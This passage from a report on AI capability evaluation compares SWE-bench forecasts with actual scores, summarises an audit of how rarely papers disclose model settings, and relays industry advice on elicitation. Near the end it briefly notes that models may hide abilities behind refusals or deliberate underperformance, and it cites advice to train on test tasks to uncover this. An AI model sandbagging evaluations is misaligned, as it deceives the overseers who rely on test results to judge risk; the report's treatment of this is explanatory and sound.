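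The low forecast was too low. According to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent in February 2026, 23 points above the prediction. It scored 78.2% and 79% in two more elaborate scaffolds. By September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had recorded 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent, 16 months before the simple scaffold was forecast to reach 90%.

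The forecast gap between low and high elicitation was 30 points, but the actual gap for the best model was about 3. The gap was wider for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68.4% in mini-SWE-agent and 76% in SWE-agent. Some of the forecast error may be due to the scaffolds, because Pimpale and colleagues limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens, while mini-SWE-agent runs under its own limits. But they had also warned that their method did not account for new models trained to reason at length, which probably explains more of the error. The best scaffolds of early 2025 had separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and trying again, and newer models seem to do most of this without them.

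The weights changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, so training may have built in what the old scaffolds used to supply. The result therefore doesn't prove that those scaffolds had revealed an ability the models already had. For forecasting, a score in the best available scaffold was a good guide to what a newer model would soon do in a simple one, while the trend in simple-scaffold scores was not.

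### What published evaluations leave out

To interpret a failure, or to guess whether a gain will transfer, a reader has to know how the researchers ran the model. Most papers don't provide enough detail. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They used a language model to extract the details, checked a sample by hand, and could read the full text of 4,766. These are the shares of the full texts that disclosed each setting, counting only papers where it applied:

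| Setting | Papers that disclose it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

The last figure, 36 of 3,052 papers, covers the settings researchers used to run the model, but not the date. The share has risen from 0.6% of papers published in 2023 to 3.0% of those from 2026, but is still tiny. Preet and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 showed that the reasoning mode alone can change a score enough to determine a paper's conclusion.

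The papers also tested old models. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, even the best model in the median paper trailed the best one available at the time by a wide margin, roughly 1.3 times as large as Claude Opus 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That estimate relies on guessed test dates for most papers, and among the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the gap was about a third as large. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A reader of such an abstract can easily mistake a lower bound on one old model's capability for an upper limit on what any model can do.

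In a test they planned in advance, Gringras and Salahshoor found no support for the idea that the papers reporting failures had tested the weakest models. Papers with negative conclusions used models about as far behind the frontier as papers with positive ones. The audit also can't show that any particular conclusion is wrong, since nobody reran the experiments with better models or settings.

One illustration of how omissions could add up starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, such as an older model, no reasoning and no tools, which reduce the score to 9.9%. The figure is purely illustrative. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements, each of those three also changes the model, and multiplying the losses assumes that they are independent. Still, small losses compound, and nine losses of 10% each would leave only 39% of the original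 score.

As a remedy, they propose a checklist whose core items are the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether reasoning was on. Authors can state all three in about two sentences.

### What developers and evaluators now advise

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI developers, accepts that a test result depends on how hard the testers tried. In its account of industry practice, it advises testers to match their effort to what the relevant users or attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. For dangerous skills, it recommends testing versions of the model with fewer safety restrictions, possibly with extra training on the skill, because a refusal can look like an inability. Taylor and colleagues go further and recommend that developers train the model on examples of the test task itself to remove any hidden underperformance.

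The Frontier Model Forum also advises caution about negative results, because they may reflect the design of the test. A model that fails with today's tools may pass the same test with later ones, and techniques often improve rapidly in the months after a release. Developers can therefore leave a margin below the level of ability that would worry them, or treat a result as valid only until a scheduled retest. On SWE-bench Verified, a margin based on the low-elicitation forecast would have needed to be at least 23 points to last one year.
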